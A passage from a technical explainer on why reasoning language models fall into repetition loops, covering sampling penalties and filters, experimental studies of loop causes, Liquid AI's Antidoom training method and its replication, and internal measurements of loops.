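The repetition penalty divides each positive logit, so it still has some effect when both tokens have appeared. But its strength depends on the size of the logits as well as the gap between them. Logits of 30 and 26 give the same probabilities as 10 and 6, but a penalty of 1.15 on the first token alone raises the second token's probability to 48% in the first case and 6.3% in the second. The same penalty value may therefore affect one model much more than another.

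#### Why the frequency penalty harms mathematics

A frequency penalty eventually overcomes any fixed gap between the logits of a loop token and its rival, because it grows each time the loop repeats. For example, with a penalty of 0.1, a loop token that has appeared 60 times falls from a logit of 10 to 4, while a rival that has appeared 10 times falls from 6 to 5 and becomes the more likely token.

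But the penalty grows with every use of a token, and mathematics repeats the same few tokens. If the equals sign has appeared 200 times in a long solution, a penalty of 0.1 lowers its logit by 20. The model then avoids writing an equals sign even where it is the only correct token. Digits, brackets and variable names have the same problem, and it gets worse as the solution gets longer.

#### Filters that close the way out

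Top-p can cancel the effect of temperature. With top-p at 0.95, the software keeps the most probable tokens until their total reaches 95% and discards the rest. In the example with no penalty, the loop token has a probability of 98.2% at a temperature of 1.0, so it reaches the threshold alone and the step is effectively greedy decoding. The rival survives in only two of the table's twelve cases, where its probability is 6.3% and 7.6%. Both have a temperature of 1.0, a penalty and a rival the model hasn't used. A real vocabulary contains many rivals whose probabilities add up, so top-p removes every alternative less often than it does with two tokens.

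This may be one reason why Qwen3.5's settings combine a temperature of 1.0 with a presence penalty. It also makes DeepSeek V4 Pro's top-p of 1.0 important, because that value turns off top-p filtering.

Min-p, another filter, discards any token whose probability is below a chosen fraction of the top token's. The program llama.cpp sets this fraction to 0.1 by default, according to *How to Run QwQ-32B Effectively*, a guide from Unsloth, a company that makes tools for running models. That setting would discard the rival in every case in the table. Qwen recommends 0 for QwQ, and Unsloth says 0.01 also works well.

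The effect of temperature also depends on when it is applied. With Qwen's example command for running QwQ, llama.cpp applies top-k, top-p and min-p first and the temperature last, so raising the temperature can't bring back a token that a filter has removed.

### What tests of temperature found

Pipis and colleagues tested open reasoning models on AIME at six temperatures from 0 to 1.0. Looping decreased as the temperature rose in every model. It largely disappeared at the higher temperatures in the OpenThinker3 family, where 30% of the smallest model's greedy responses looped. But the OpenThinker3 models still wrote much longer responses than their teacher, QwQ-32B. Pipis and colleagues call temperature a stopgap because it helps the model get past its learning errors without correcting them.

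Xie and colleagues compared greedy decoding with sampling at a temperature of 0.6 on the R1 distillations. On GPQA-Diamond, sampling reduced the share of chunks that were word salad from 73% to 25% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 88% to 42% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. It also shortened the smaller model's average response from 23,449 tokens to 7,790.

Accuracy mostly held steady or improved. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the smaller model rose from 72.2% to 81.6% and the larger one from 87.6% to 90.8%. The larger model lost 1.5 points, or three of 198 questions, on GPQA-Diamond. For these models, there is little reason to choose greedy decoding.

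Raising the temperature seems to prevent loops better than it ends them, at least in the smaller model. On GPQA-Diamond, once repetition began, 97% of the remaining chunks were word salad under greedy decoding and 94% at a temperature of 0.6. The large drop in the overall share of word salad must therefore have come mainly from loops that started later or never started. On AIME 2025, the same figure fell from 99% to 60%, so the model escaped its loops more often there.

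Numerical loops are harder to remove. In LoopBench, Duan and colleagues still found them in the Qwen3 models at a temperature of 1.0. When a task calls for hundreds of digits, the model can be almost certain of each one, so raising the temperature makes little difference. Where the correct answer does repeat, more randomness would only introduce mistakes.

Even a normal temperature may not prevent looping on a particular prompt. Gemma 4 looped on factual lists at a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.95, and Lazaridis and colleagues found that the loops persisted through most changes to the sampling settings.

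### What tests of penalties found

Xie and colleagues also tested the three penalties on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B at a temperature of 0.6. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | No penalty | Repetition | Presence | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 89.76 | 86.05 | 89.61 | 78.54 |
| MATH-500 | 90.80 | 87.20 | 89.80 | 43.80 |
| AIME 2025 | 37.92 | 25.83 | 41.67 | 13.33 |
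| GPQA-Diamond | 43.43 | 49.49 | 48.48 | 36.87 |

The frequency penalty reduced accuracy the most. On MATH-500 it cut the number of correct answers from 454 to 219 out of 500. The relative loss was about 12% on GSM8K, 52% on MATH-500 and 65% on AIME 2025. Without a penalty, responses averaged about 600, 3,600 and 15,300 tokens on these three sets, so the loss grew with solution length, as one would expect from a penalty that increases each time a token is used. The loss on GPQA-Diamond was smaller, perhaps because it is a multiple-choice test and its solutions contain more prose.

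The repetition penalty lowered the score on all three sets of maths problems. It raised the score on GPQA-Diamond by 12 questions out of 198, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

Xie and colleagues conclude that the penalties are too volatile to use. Their results support this for the frequency penalty, and to a lesser extent for the repetition penalty, but not for the presence penalty. The presence penalty made almost no difference on GSM8K and MATH-500, and scores on the other two sets were slightly higher with it, though these gains may be due to chance. The scores don't show whether any of the penalties reduced looping, because a model can loop less and still get the same number of answers right.

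Lazaridis and colleagues found that repetition penalties of 1.15 and above reduced repetition in Gemma 4 in several cases. But when they set the penalty to 1.30 and asked the E4B model for a Rust program, 22 of 30 outputs ran to the maximum length while their syntax got steadily worse.

In one of these outputs, the model used `writeln!`, Rust's command for writing a line of text, several times and then switched to `writable!`, which doesn't exist in Rust. The penalty also affected refusals, turning "I cannot help with that" into "I cannot help with thus".

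A repetition penalty of 1.30 can make a wrong token more likely than the correct one in cases where 1.15 does not. Suppose the correct token has appeared before and has a logit of 20, and a wrong token that hasn't appeared has a logit of 16. A penalty of 1.15 lowers the correct token's logit to 17.4, which is still higher than 16, but a penalty of 1.30 lowers it to 15.4. In the Rust tests, E4B's code was unaffected at 1.15, and the 31-billion-parameter model showed no harm, though Lazaridis and colleagues expect the larger model to have the same problem on other prompts.

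A loop detector could miss this kind of failure. The broken Rust programs used up the whole budget, as a loop does, but the text kept changing. Anyone who measured only verbatim repetition might conclude that the penalty had worked.

### What to set and what to watch

The best starting point is the developer's recommended setting for the exact model and type of task. If there is none, the evidence from open reasoning models favours a temperature of about 0.6 over greedy decoding. People often choose temperature 0 for repeatable results, but they can instead fix the random seed, or run each test several times and average the scores, as DeepSeek advises. Liquid AI found that low temperature worked best once training had removed the loops, so it isn't harmful in itself.

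A default min-p of 0.1 can undo the benefit of a higher temperature, so it helps to check which filters are active, and in what order the software applies them, before adding a penalty. If the filters match the recommended settings and the model still loops, the next step is to raise the temperature towards 1.0 and compare accuracy on the actual task.

Of the three penalties, a presence penalty of up to about 1.5 is the safest to try for general reasoning. Qwen turns it off for precise coding, which is sensible because code has to reuse the same names. If a repetition penalty is necessary, a value near 1.15 is a better choice than 1.30 because it has done less visible harm, although the right value depends on the model. A frequency penalty is a poor choice for mathematics.

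Accuracy and the share of responses that finish within the budget help show whether any of these changes worked. It also helps to check some of the outputs for mixed languages, odd word choices and invented names in code. A penalty can push a model to say the same thing in new words, which would turn a verbatim loop into a semantic one. Most of the detection rules described earlier would then show an improvement even though the model was still making no progress.

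Reading the trace can also show whether there is a loop at all. In a post titled *Qwen 3.8 get stuck in massive 20k–50k token thinking loops on SGLang?*, a user described Qwen3.8-27B thinking for 45 to more than 80 minutes before it wrote any code. The user had already tried changing the temperature, lowering the reasoning effort and setting a thinking budget of 2,048 tokens. The prompts were large coding plans, so the model may have been planning at great length rather than repeating itself. If so, a stronger penalty on repeated tokens would probably make the code worse without shortening the thinking.

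Sampling settings can't do much once a loop has become nearly certain. A temperature high enough to break the loop would also add errors to the rest of the trace, because it also applies to the steps the model was getting right. Sampling settings also can't supply missing knowledge. If a different setting stops Gemma 4 from looping over an episode title it can't recall, its episode list will still be wrong.

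## Finding what starts a loop, and training it away

Sampling settings change which token the software picks, but not the probabilities the model assigns to tokens. To prevent loops at the source, developers need to know why repeating a step becomes more probable than taking a new one. Pipis and colleagues trace loops to errors a model makes while learning from its training data, while Duan and colleagues point to the model's situation just before the loop. Liquid AI has since trained models at the exact token where loops begin, which tests both explanations in practice.

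### Loops as errors in learning

Pipis and colleagues observe that OpenThinker3-1.5B loops far more than its teacher, QwQ-32B. Distillation trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. A student that matched them perfectly would loop no more often than the teacher, so some of this student's probabilities must be wrong in a way that favours repetition.

Pipis and colleagues divide a model's possible next actions, each a short run of tokens that carries out one logical step, into two kinds. A progress-making action, such as the next line of a proof, moves towards the answer. A cyclic action, such as restating a fact or starting over, returns to something already in the text. Cyclic actions are easy to learn because they look much the same in every problem, whereas the right progress-making action is different each time and often hard to learn. If the student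 can't tell which of several hard steps is correct, it spreads its probability across all of them, while the easy cyclic action keeps its full share. They call this risk aversion, although it can happen without the model weighing any risks.

Their Proposition 3.1 gives an exact version. Suppose there are n equally common kinds of context. In kind i, the training data continues with a hard action a(i) with probability 1 − p, and with the same easy action a(0) with probability p. The learner can't tell the n kinds apart, so it must use a single set of probabilities q for all of them. Training minimizes the average loss:

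loss = −p·log q(0) − ((1 − p)/n)·Σ log q(i), with the sum running over the n hard actions.

Given that the probabilities must sum to 1, the minimum is at q(0) = p for the easy action and q(i) = (1 − p)/n for each hard action. The learner gives each action a probability equal to its frequency across all the contexts the learner confuses.

If p = 0.3, the actions in the training data make progress 70% of the time. If the student can't distinguish between five hard actions, it gives each a probability of 0.70/5 = 0.14 and the easy action 0.30. Greedy decoding then picks the easy action. If that action returns the model to the same decision with the same probabilities, the model will keep picking it until the budget runs out.

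| Hard actions the student confuses (n) | Probability of each | Probability of the easy action | Greedy decoding picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | The correct step |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.30 | One of the two hard steps |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.30 | The easy action |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.30 | The easy action |

Greedy decoding prefers the easy action whenever n is greater than (1 − p)/p, which is 2.33 here, so the switch comes at n = 3. This threshold rises sharply as cyclic actions become rarer in the training data. With p = 0.05, the student would have to confuse 20 hard actions before greedy decoding preferred the easy one. This may be why many ordinary instruction-tuned models loop less than reasoning models, whose training traces contain a lot of restating and backtracking.

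The proposition is about whole actions, but greedy decoding chooses one token at a time. If all five hard steps began with the same word, that word would have a probability of 0.70, and the model would choose it over the first word of the easy action. The model would then be committed to one of the five steps, though perhaps a wrong one. Risk aversion can therefore cause a loop under greedy decoding only if the candidate steps diverge within their first few tokens.

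### The star-graph experiments

Pipis and colleagues avoided this complication by testing the idea on a task where every action is a single token. They adapted a star-graph puzzle that Bachmann and Nagarajan introduced in 2024. A star graph has a central node, the root, with several separate paths leading out. The model receives a shuffled list of the connections, a start node that leads only to the root, and a goal at the end of one path. It has to write a route from the start to the goal. The nodes have new random labels each time, so the model can't memorize routes.

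Every node except the root has only one way forward, which the model can look up in the list. At the root, it has to work out which path ends at the goal, and transformers trained on next-token prediction often fail to learn this when the paths are long.

The training routes imitate a reasoning trace that sometimes starts over. As in the example above, at each node the route moves one step towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3. A perfect student would never jump back under greedy decoding. A student that can't choose between five paths should give each one 0.14, which is less than the 0.3 for jumping back, and so go back and forth between the start and the root.

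A transformer with 85 million parameters did this after being trained from scratch on two million of these routes. With five paths of four steps each, its greedy output mostly alternated between the start and the root. It reached the goal in 5.48% of tests, while picking a path at random would succeed in 20%. With paths of two steps, the same kind of model learned to choose the right path almost every time and never looped under greedy decoding.

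In this example, lowering the temperature makes the model more likely to jump back. At a temperature of 1.0, jumping back has a probability of 0.30 and each of the five paths has 0.14. By the softmax formula, the chance of jumping back on each visit to the root rises to 48% at 0.5 and 90% at 0.2. At 0.2, the model should return to the start about nine times before it tries a path. The trained model returned fewer times, 6.2 on average, because its probability of jumping back tended to fall as the visits added up.

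Raising the temperature ended most of the looping but didn't help the model choose the right path. Accuracy at the higher temperatures was only about 20%, because the training routes never included a wrong path and the model tended to return to the path it had already tried. Pipis and colleagues then trained a second model on routes that included some wrong turns. At a temperature of 1.0, it reached the goal in 72% of tests but needed 67.4 tokens on average, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. The OpenThinker3 students similarly produced overlong traces at higher temperatures.

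A model that is too small can have the same problem even when the task is learnable. On the two-step paths, with a larger set of node labels, a 12-layer model never jumped back from the root under greedy decoding, while a 2-layer model did so about 10 times per test and a 1-layer model about 53 times. Under the proposition, the easy action should keep its original probability of 0.30. At the root, however, the 1-layer model gave it 0.53 when each test counted equally, and the 2-layer model gave it 0.36. Small models therefore seem to spread probability over the hard actions and also give the easy one too much, which would make them loop even more.

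In another variation, Pipis and colleagues replaced one training route in a thousand with a route that only looped. This hardly affected the model's first few choices, but once the model had returned to the start several times, the probability that it would return again climbed towards 1. At a temperature of 0.2, the average number of returns rose from 6.2 to 33.5. Real training data contains some text that repeats at length, so a similar effect may help explain why real models become more certain as a loop continues.

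### Making the same mistake again

Risk aversion doesn't explain every loop. Sometimes a model does move forward, reaches a dead end, starts over and takes the same wrong turn.

Pipis and colleagues produced this behaviour by removing the difficulty at the root. In the new training routes, the walk picks one of the five paths at random, follows it to the end, and returns to the start if the goal isn't there. Each path has a correct probability of 0.2 at the root, so none is hard to learn. The trained model's probabilities were off by only about 0.05, but under greedy decoding even a tiny error decides which path the model picks. The errors also persisted from one visit to the next, so the model kept going back to the same one or two paths. On average, it visited the path it chose most often nearly 12 times per test, and it reached the goal in only 44% of tests.

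The model's preference for certain paths must come partly from what it learned, and not just from copying its own earlier choices. On consecutive visits to the root, the top choice was the same 80% of the time and the runner-up 60% of the time. If the order had been random on each visit, either figure would have been about 20%. Copying can't explain the runner-up's consistency, because greedy decoding never chooses the runner-up. Pipis and colleagues call this preference a bias towards temporally correlated errors.

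These errors are small, so randomness can overcome them. At the positive temperatures tested, accuracy rose to about 99%, and at temperature 1.0 the routes were no longer than the ideal ones. Changing the training data worked better. In the new training routes, the chance of picking a path fell by 0.1 once the walk had visited it, and the unvisited paths shared the difference. After one visit, the visited path has a probability of 0.1 and each of the others 0.225, so an error of 0.05 can't make the visited path more likely than an unvisited one. The model trained on these routes never repeated a path under greedy decoding and solved every test.

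The two mechanisms can also combine. In a version with ten paths, the training routes took the correct path half the time and each of four wrong ones 12.5% of the time. A student that can't identify the correct path can still recognize a wrong one it has just tried, because that path appears in the text. Its best prediction gives that path its true 12.5% and splits the remaining 87.5% over the other nine, at 9.7% each, which makes the path that just failed the most probable choice. Greedy decoding solved 15% of these tests, compared with 80% at a temperature of 1.0.

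### The I-5 trace

OpenThinker3-1.5B produced a real example on Problem I-5 of AIME 2025. The problem asks how many eight-digit numbers that use each of the digits 1 to 8 once are divisible by 22, and how far that count is from 2025. (The count is 2,304, so the answer is 279.)

Under greedy decoding, the model correctly works out that the last digit must be even. It also finds that the four digits in the odd positions must add up to 18, and so must the four in the even positions. It then calls the last digit E and mistakenly makes the other three digits in the even positions add up to 18 instead of 18 − E. This would mean that E is 0, which isn't one of the digits.

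The model writes that this is a contradiction and goes back to the rule for divisibility by 11. It derives 18 again, makes the same mistake and reaches the same contradiction. It does this about five more times in different words, which makes it a semantic loop. Here the model repeats a whole chain of reasoning with the same faulty step, whereas in the I-7 trace it made almost no progress.

The model leaves this loop by making a new mistake, replacing a correct 36 in one of its equations with 36 − E. For E = 2, it then looks for three digits that add up to 17, when the right total is 16. It finds all three sets (8 + 6 + 3, 8 + 5 + 4 and 7 + 6 + 4) and only has to count them before going on to E = 4. Instead, it rewrites the line about 7 + 6 + 4 in a verbatim loop that never ends. Pipis and colleagues see correlated errors in the semantic loop and risk aversion in the verbatim one.

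### Letting the teacher take over

If these loops come from errors in the student's learning, the teacher should be able to continue from the same text without looping. Pipis and colleagues cut the I-7 trace at the start of its final loop, and the I-5 trace at both its first contradiction and the start of its final loop. They had both models continue from each cut, five times with greedy decoding and 50 times at each of two temperatures. GPT-5 judged whether each sampled continuation made progress.

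| Where the continuation starts | Temperature | Student made progress | Teacher made progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-7, final loop | 0.7 | 1 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
| I-7, final loop | 1.0 | 8 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| I-5, first contradiction | 0.7 | 19 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| I-5, first contradiction | 1.0 | 21 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| I-5, final loop | 0.7 | 10 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
| I-5, final loop | 1.0 | 27 of 50 | 42 of 50 |

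On I-7, the teacher escaped the loop in all five greedy runs, while the student looped every time. One of the teacher's two distinct continuations reached the correct answer, and the other missed a case and undercounted. At the first contradiction in I-5, the teacher found the mistake immediately and solved the problem every time. The student repeated the mistake two or three more times before noticing it, and later got stuck.

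At the final loop in I-5, the teacher got stuck in the same loop as the student in all five greedy runs. The teacher may have learning errors of its own. The text it had to continue was also worse, because by then the student had repeated a contradiction several times and started copying out the same sums. Such text can apparently make even a much better model loop, so the student's learning errors can't be the only cause.

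A higher temperature helped the student most when it needed to stop rewriting a line. Its successes rose from 10 to 27 at the final loop in I-5, but barely changed at the contradiction, where it needed to find a faulty equation. At the final loop, "progress" meant only that the model finished counting the three-digit sets for E = 2. That count was based on the wrong total, so a continuation could pass the test and still lead to a wrong answer.

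Pipis and colleagues say that these traces are consistent with their mechanisms but don't capture all the details. In the star graph, they can list every action and its probability. In a real trace, the same step can be worded in countless ways, so they can't reliably group continuations into actions or measure each action's probability. Several causes also act at once and are hard to separate. The comparison covers three points in two traces from one pair of models, and the teacher has about 20 times as many parameters as the student. It shows that a better model often makes progress where the student doesn't, but not how the student's training produced the difference.

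Earlier versions of the paper give different results for the star-graph experiments. Pipis and colleagues retrained those models after a reader, Taehyun Kim, pointed out a mistake in how the training code handled padding, the filler tokens that make sequences equal in length. Their main conclusions stayed the same.

### Impasses and repeating digits

Duan and colleagues looked for triggers in real traces from LoopBench. They conclude that statement loops usually follow an impasse, where the model can't find a solution but keeps making attempts. Before the wording starts to repeat, the text contains more and more sentences that express doubt about the current approach and propose another, many of them beginning with "But" or "Wait".

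They compared 50 traces that looped with 50 that didn't, and counted words of this kind at different stages. The words were most frequent just before the verbatim repetition began, and the model's attention to earlier copies of them peaked at the same point. Duan and colleagues call them high-entropy tokens because the model's predictions tend to be uncertain where they appear. They think these words take up so much of the model's attention that they help cause the loop.

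They explain numerical loops differently. Square roots and long divisions can produce long runs of repeating digits, such as a string of zeros. These digits soon fill the recent text, which strongly influences the next token, so the model continues the pattern. The model doesn't need to reach an impasse first, which fits the finding that base and instruction-tuned models have numerical loops about as often as reasoning models do.

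For statement loops, this account and the learning-error account are largely compatible. In both, the model reaches a step it can't take and falls back on a familiar move, and each repetition makes another more likely. Both fit the fact that statement loops are mainly a problem of reasoning models, which learn from their training data to doubt, restate and retry. The impasse is what a reader sees in the trace, and it may occur because the next action is hard and the model spreads its probability over many candidates. The two studies disagree mainly about the effect of model size, as described earlier.

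Neither study shows what causes a loop in a real reasoning model. Duan and colleagues found that words like "Wait" become more frequent before a loop, but they didn't remove or replace them to see whether the loop still occurred. A model already going over the same idea in different words will write "Wait" often, so these words could be a symptom. Such words also begin many useful corrections. Pipis and colleagues changed the causes and observed the effects, but only in models trained on star graphs.

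Some loops fit neither account well. When the Phi-4 reasoning models got stuck announcing their answers, no mathematical impasse remained, although ending the response may be a step they had learned badly. Numerical loops might also fit the learning-error account. After several hundred zeros, writing another zero is easy, but stopping at the right place requires an accurate count. Pipis and colleagues didn't test this explanation. Neither study explains why one impasse leads to a loop while another leads to a wrong answer or an admission of failure.

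### Training against whole looping answers

If loops come from what a model has learned, further training should be able to reduce them. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking*, the January 2026 announcement of a small reasoning model, gives the looping rate after each stage of training:

| Training stage | Outputs that looped |
|---|---|
| Mid-training, which included reasoning traces | 15.74% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces | 14.98% |
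| Preference training | 4.32% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.36% |

Fine-tuning the model to imitate more reasoning traces made almost no difference, as the learning-error account would predict if the model still couldn't tell the hard steps apart.

Preference training uses pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and makes the model more likely to write the preferred one. For each prompt, Liquid AI generated five answers by sampling and one by greedy decoding, and a language model scored them. The highest-scoring answer became the preferred one. If any of the six looped, a looping answer became the rejected one regardless of its score. This cut the looping rate by about 70%.

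In the reinforcement learning stage, Liquid AI trained the model on tasks with answers that a program can check, and penalized repeated n-grams early on. The looping rate fell by another 90% or so, but the penalty may not explain the whole drop, because this stage also rewarded correct answers. Reinforcement learning doesn't always reduce looping. Phi-4-reasoning-plus is Phi-4-reasoning with a light round of reinforcement learning added, and the two looped at nearly the same rate, 45% and 43%, in tests by Pipis and colleagues.

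The final figure of 0.36% comes from Liquid AI's own set of prompts. In a small experiment by Lazaridis and colleagues, the released model looped in four of nine outputs.

### Training at the token where the loop begins

In July 2026 Liquid AI published Antidoom, a method that corrects loops by changing the model's preference at a single position in each trace. This is narrower than rejecting a whole answer, which also rejects the tokens before the loop, even though thousands of them may have been fine.

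Antidoom first runs the model at a low temperature on prompts that tend to cause loops. When it detects a loop, it finds the first token of the first repeat. In the earlier example where "So the last digit must be even" appears eight times, this is the "So" that begins the second copy. At that point the model has written the sentence only once, so the repetition has had little chance to reinforce itself.

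These were the most common onset tokens in an early checkpoint of LFM2.5-2.6B:

| Token | Loops it began | Share |
|---|---|---|
| the | 2,277 | 11.39% |
| So | 902 | 4.51% |
| Alternatively | 644 | 3.22% |
| Wait | 511 | 2.56% |
| But | 493 | 2.46% |

Liquid AI describes these as overtrained tokens that the model falls back on when uncertain. "Alternatively", "Wait" and "But" fit this description and match what Duan and colleagues found before statement loops. But "the" is one of the most common words in English, and it probably tops the list partly because repeats can begin mid-sentence. The table would be better evidence if it also gave each token's frequency in text that didn't loop. The five tokens together began only 24% of the loops, so banning a few words like "Wait" would miss most of them.

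The onset token becomes the rejected token for that position. Antidoom then takes the model's most probable alternatives there, removes very short tokens and those that aren't words or numbers, and keeps up to 20 as chosen tokens. It also limits how often any one token appears in the training data. Otherwise the model would mostly learn to avoid "Wait", "So" and "the", which it needs for ordinary reasoning.

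### How FTPO changes the model

The training objective is called Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO). It is a variant of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common form of preference training that compares whole answers and discourages the model from moving too far from a reference copy of itself. FTPO differs in four ways:

- It trains only the last token of an unfinished text, so everything before the loop serves as context.
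- It raises several chosen tokens together. With only one, the model might learn a new habit in place of the old one.
- It measures how far the model has moved from the reference copy by comparing logits, without first turning them into probabilities. Softmax makes all probabilities depend on each other, so a change to one token would put pressure on every other token in the vocabulary.
- It allows the logits of the chosen and rejected tokens to move fairly freely, but holds the rest of the vocabulary close to its original values.

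Liquid AI trains with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a smaller set of adjustments to them. For the LFM2.5-2.6B checkpoint, collecting 20,000 examples took about an hour on eight GPUs, and training took one to two hours on one GPU.

The training has to stop early. Liquid AI stops when the chosen tokens score higher than the rejected one in 35% of the examples. This typically reduced looping from 20–30% of outputs to 1–2%, whereas longer training tended to damage the model and often created new loops. Surprisingly, 35% is enough, even though the rejected token still scores higher in most of the examples. The training probably also changes the text before the onset, so the model reaches the same position less often.

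One round of training can also expose other weak points, where different tokens start new loops, so Liquid AI repeats the whole procedure. We should expect new loops if the model still can't work out the next step, because blocking one easy action leaves others available.

### What Liquid AI measured

Antidoom reduced the looping rate of Qwen3.5-4B under greedy decoding from 22.9% to 1%, and that of the LFM2.5-2.6B checkpoint from 10.2% to 1.4%. Benchmark scores rose for both models. Liquid AI attributes LFM2.5-2.6B's improvement entirely to reduced looping, because the training examples contain no new mathematics or code. This is plausible, since looping traces rarely reach an answer.

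The scores at different temperatures support this explanation. Before the training, the LFM2.5-2.6B checkpoint scored better as the temperature rose and looping became less common. Afterwards, both models scored best at low temperatures and did worse as the temperature approached 1.0. Liquid AI concludes that much of the benefit of a high temperature may have come from avoiding loops, and that reasoning models may not need one to explore different solutions.

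This agrees with the star-graph experiment in which a small change to the training routes made greedy decoding work perfectly. In both cases, randomness compensated for a wrong preference and was no longer useful once training corrected that preference. Liquid AI tested only two small models, though, and larger ones may still benefit from exploration.

### An independent replication

All these results come from the company that developed the method. Lazaridis and colleagues at another company, EdgeRunner AI, followed the Antidoom procedure on Qwen3.5-4B with 20,000 training examples. They tested the trained model on the 400 separate prompts described earlier. On those prompts, Liquid AI's rule had flagged 181 of the original model's outputs, and their own rule had flagged 74.

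After training at the point where loops begin, with early stopping, neither rule found a loop in any of the 400 outputs, and the model kept its accuracy on seven benchmarks.

Of the 181 outputs that had originally looped, 68 now finished and 113 still ran to the token limit. Across all 400 prompts, the number of outputs that finished rose from 95 to 189, so more than half still ran out of tokens. Lazaridis and colleagues didn't report what the model was writing in the 113 unfinished outputs, so it isn't clear how many were still repeating themselves.

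In the 68 outputs that finished, the main obstacle seems to have been a bad preference at the onset, since the model could go on once it no longer repeated itself. The 113 are what we would expect if the model didn't know how to continue, because FTPO makes the repeated step less likely without teaching the correct one.

The replication also confirmed that training for too long can do harm. Lazaridis and colleagues trained another model on the whole training set instead of stopping early. That model looped in 23 of the 400 outputs by their rule and in 26 by Liquid AI's, and its scores fell sharply on six of the seven benchmarks.

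Antidoom gave no overall improvement on Gemma 4 E4B, which looped in 18 of 96 outputs on factual lists both before and after the training. Four of the original loops disappeared and four new ones appeared. The procedure had produced only 2,080 training examples for this model, about a tenth of the number for Qwen, so the lack of data may explain the result. Missing knowledge probably doesn't fully explain the loops, because editing three of the model's neurons reduced the number of loops on the same prompts to two without adding any facts.

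## Measuring what changes inside the model when it loops

Training at the onset token prevents many loops, but it doesn't explain why a model rarely stops repeating itself once it has begun. To find out, researchers have measured the model's probabilities, hidden states and attention. Most of the measurements in reasoning models come from Duan and colleagues, who studied R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Qwen3-8B. They conclude that a loop is a distinct internal state into which the model collapses, but several of their measurements would probably look the same in any model whose context contains repeated text.

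### Before the wording repeats

Words such as "But" and "Wait" are most frequent just before a statement loop, and attention to earlier copies of them peaks at the same point. Duan and colleagues measured this attention by taking such a word at the start of a sentence and adding up its attention to earlier copies of the same word. They left out the first few tokens and the latest 128, which receive a lot of attention in any trace.

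The two peaks aren't independent. If each earlier "But" receives 0.2% of the attention, ten copies receive 2% and thirty receive 6%, so the total rises even when the attention per copy stays the same. If these words help cause the loop by taking up attention, as Duan and colleagues think, the attention per copy should rise, but the total share can't show whether it does.

Their second measurement, the reasoning graph, follows the whole trace. They represent each sentence as one vector, the average of the final-layer hidden states of all its tokens. The K-means algorithm then groups the sentences of that trace into 200 clusters of similar vectors. Each cluster becomes a point on the graph, and an arrow runs from each sentence's cluster to the next sentence's cluster, so the trace becomes a path.

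In the example looping traces from both models, the path starts cycling through the same clusters well before the wording repeats. One cluster from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B contains "Wait, let me think differently" and "Wait, maybe I misread the problem." Though worded differently, both mark the end of one attempt and the start of another. The graph can therefore be used to locate a semantic loop.

This evidence has some weaknesses, though. A trace with 600 sentences averages three per cluster, so the path will return to some clusters even in good reasoning. Duan and colleagues built these graphs for traces that looped, so it isn't clear how much circling is normal. They also formed the clusters from the complete trace, including the verbatim loop at the end, so the graph can only describe a loop afterwards.

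They call the circling in the hidden states a latent precursor, but the sentences are already similar in meaning at that point. An ordinary text-embedding model might detect the cycle just as early, in which case the hidden states would add no information beyond the text.

### When the verbatim loop begins

Duan and colleagues recorded the highest logit and the entropy at every step. When the tokens began to repeat, the highest logit rose sharply and the entropy fell towards zero. This happened in both numerical and statement loops, and in both models. In traces that didn't loop, the two measures kept fluctuating. The fall in entropy is more informative, because a higher top logit doesn't change the output probabilities if the other logits rise by the same amount.

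The two main studies describe the timing differently. Duan and colleagues report an immediate collapse. Pipis and colleagues found that, in the I-7 and I-5 traces, the highest next-token probability still looked fairly normal at the start of the final loop and climbed only as the repetition went on. Both could be right, since a climb over ten copies of an eight-token sentence, for example, would last only 80 tokens and look like a sudden jump on a plot of a long trace. A gradual climb would leave a short period in which ordinary sampling still has a fair chance of ending the loop.

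Low entropy also occurs outside loops. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *LoopGuard*, tested a monitor that intervened when the top token's probability stayed above 0.9 for more than six tokens in a row. About a fifth of its interventions came too early. They point out that a model can be just as confident when it writes standard formatting or other predictable text.

### One cycle compared with the next

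In a verbatim loop the same token keeps recurring, so its hidden states can be compared directly. Duan and colleagues, for example, compared the hidden state of the "But" that opens a repeated passage from one cycle to the next. They did this at every layer, and also for the separate outputs of attention and the feed-forward network.

Cosine similarity and distance measure how alike two hidden states are. The cosine similarity of two vectors a and b is a·b/(|a||b|), which equals 1 when they point in the same direction. The distance between them, |a − b|, is 0 only when they are identical. In a loop, the similarity between hidden states rose quickly with each cycle until it was almost 1, and the distance shrank to almost 0. The hidden states of the same tokens in normal text stayed further apart. Simple classifiers can also tell looping states from normal ones almost perfectly.

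Duan and colleagues call this "state collapse", but the term refers only to the similarity between hidden states at the same position in successive cycles. Within a cycle, the hidden states still have to differ for the model to write different words, so the model repeats a sequence of states rather than a single state.

### Where the attention goes

Attention is high on the first few tokens, low in the middle and high again on the most recent tokens, so a plot of attention against position in the text is V-shaped. The first tokens are called attention sinks because they attract a lot of attention whatever they contain.

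Duan and colleagues say the V-shape also occurs in normal generation, so it isn't a sign of looping. Looping changes the content of the recent text. Once an eight-token sentence has appeared 16 times in a row, it fills the latest 128 tokens, so the attention that normally goes to recent text goes to copies of that sentence. Duan and colleagues found that attention to the repeated tokens kept rising as the loop continued.

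*Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) shows a less steady pattern. In one failed chapter, the model's attention alternated between the current chapter and earlier parts of the book, in time with the repeated text. This is a single example from book-length fiction, and it needn't contradict the V-shape. Attention that follows the same course in every cycle will look steady when averaged over many cycles.

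Xu and colleagues explain mathematically why attention would repeat in this way. Many current models use rotary position embeddings, in which the attention score between two tokens depends on a vector from each token and on the distance between them. Write s(t, i) for the score that the token at position t gives to an earlier token at position i. If the loop has a period of P tokens, and the vectors are nearly the same as they were P tokens ago, then

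s(t, i) ≈ s(t − P, i − P)

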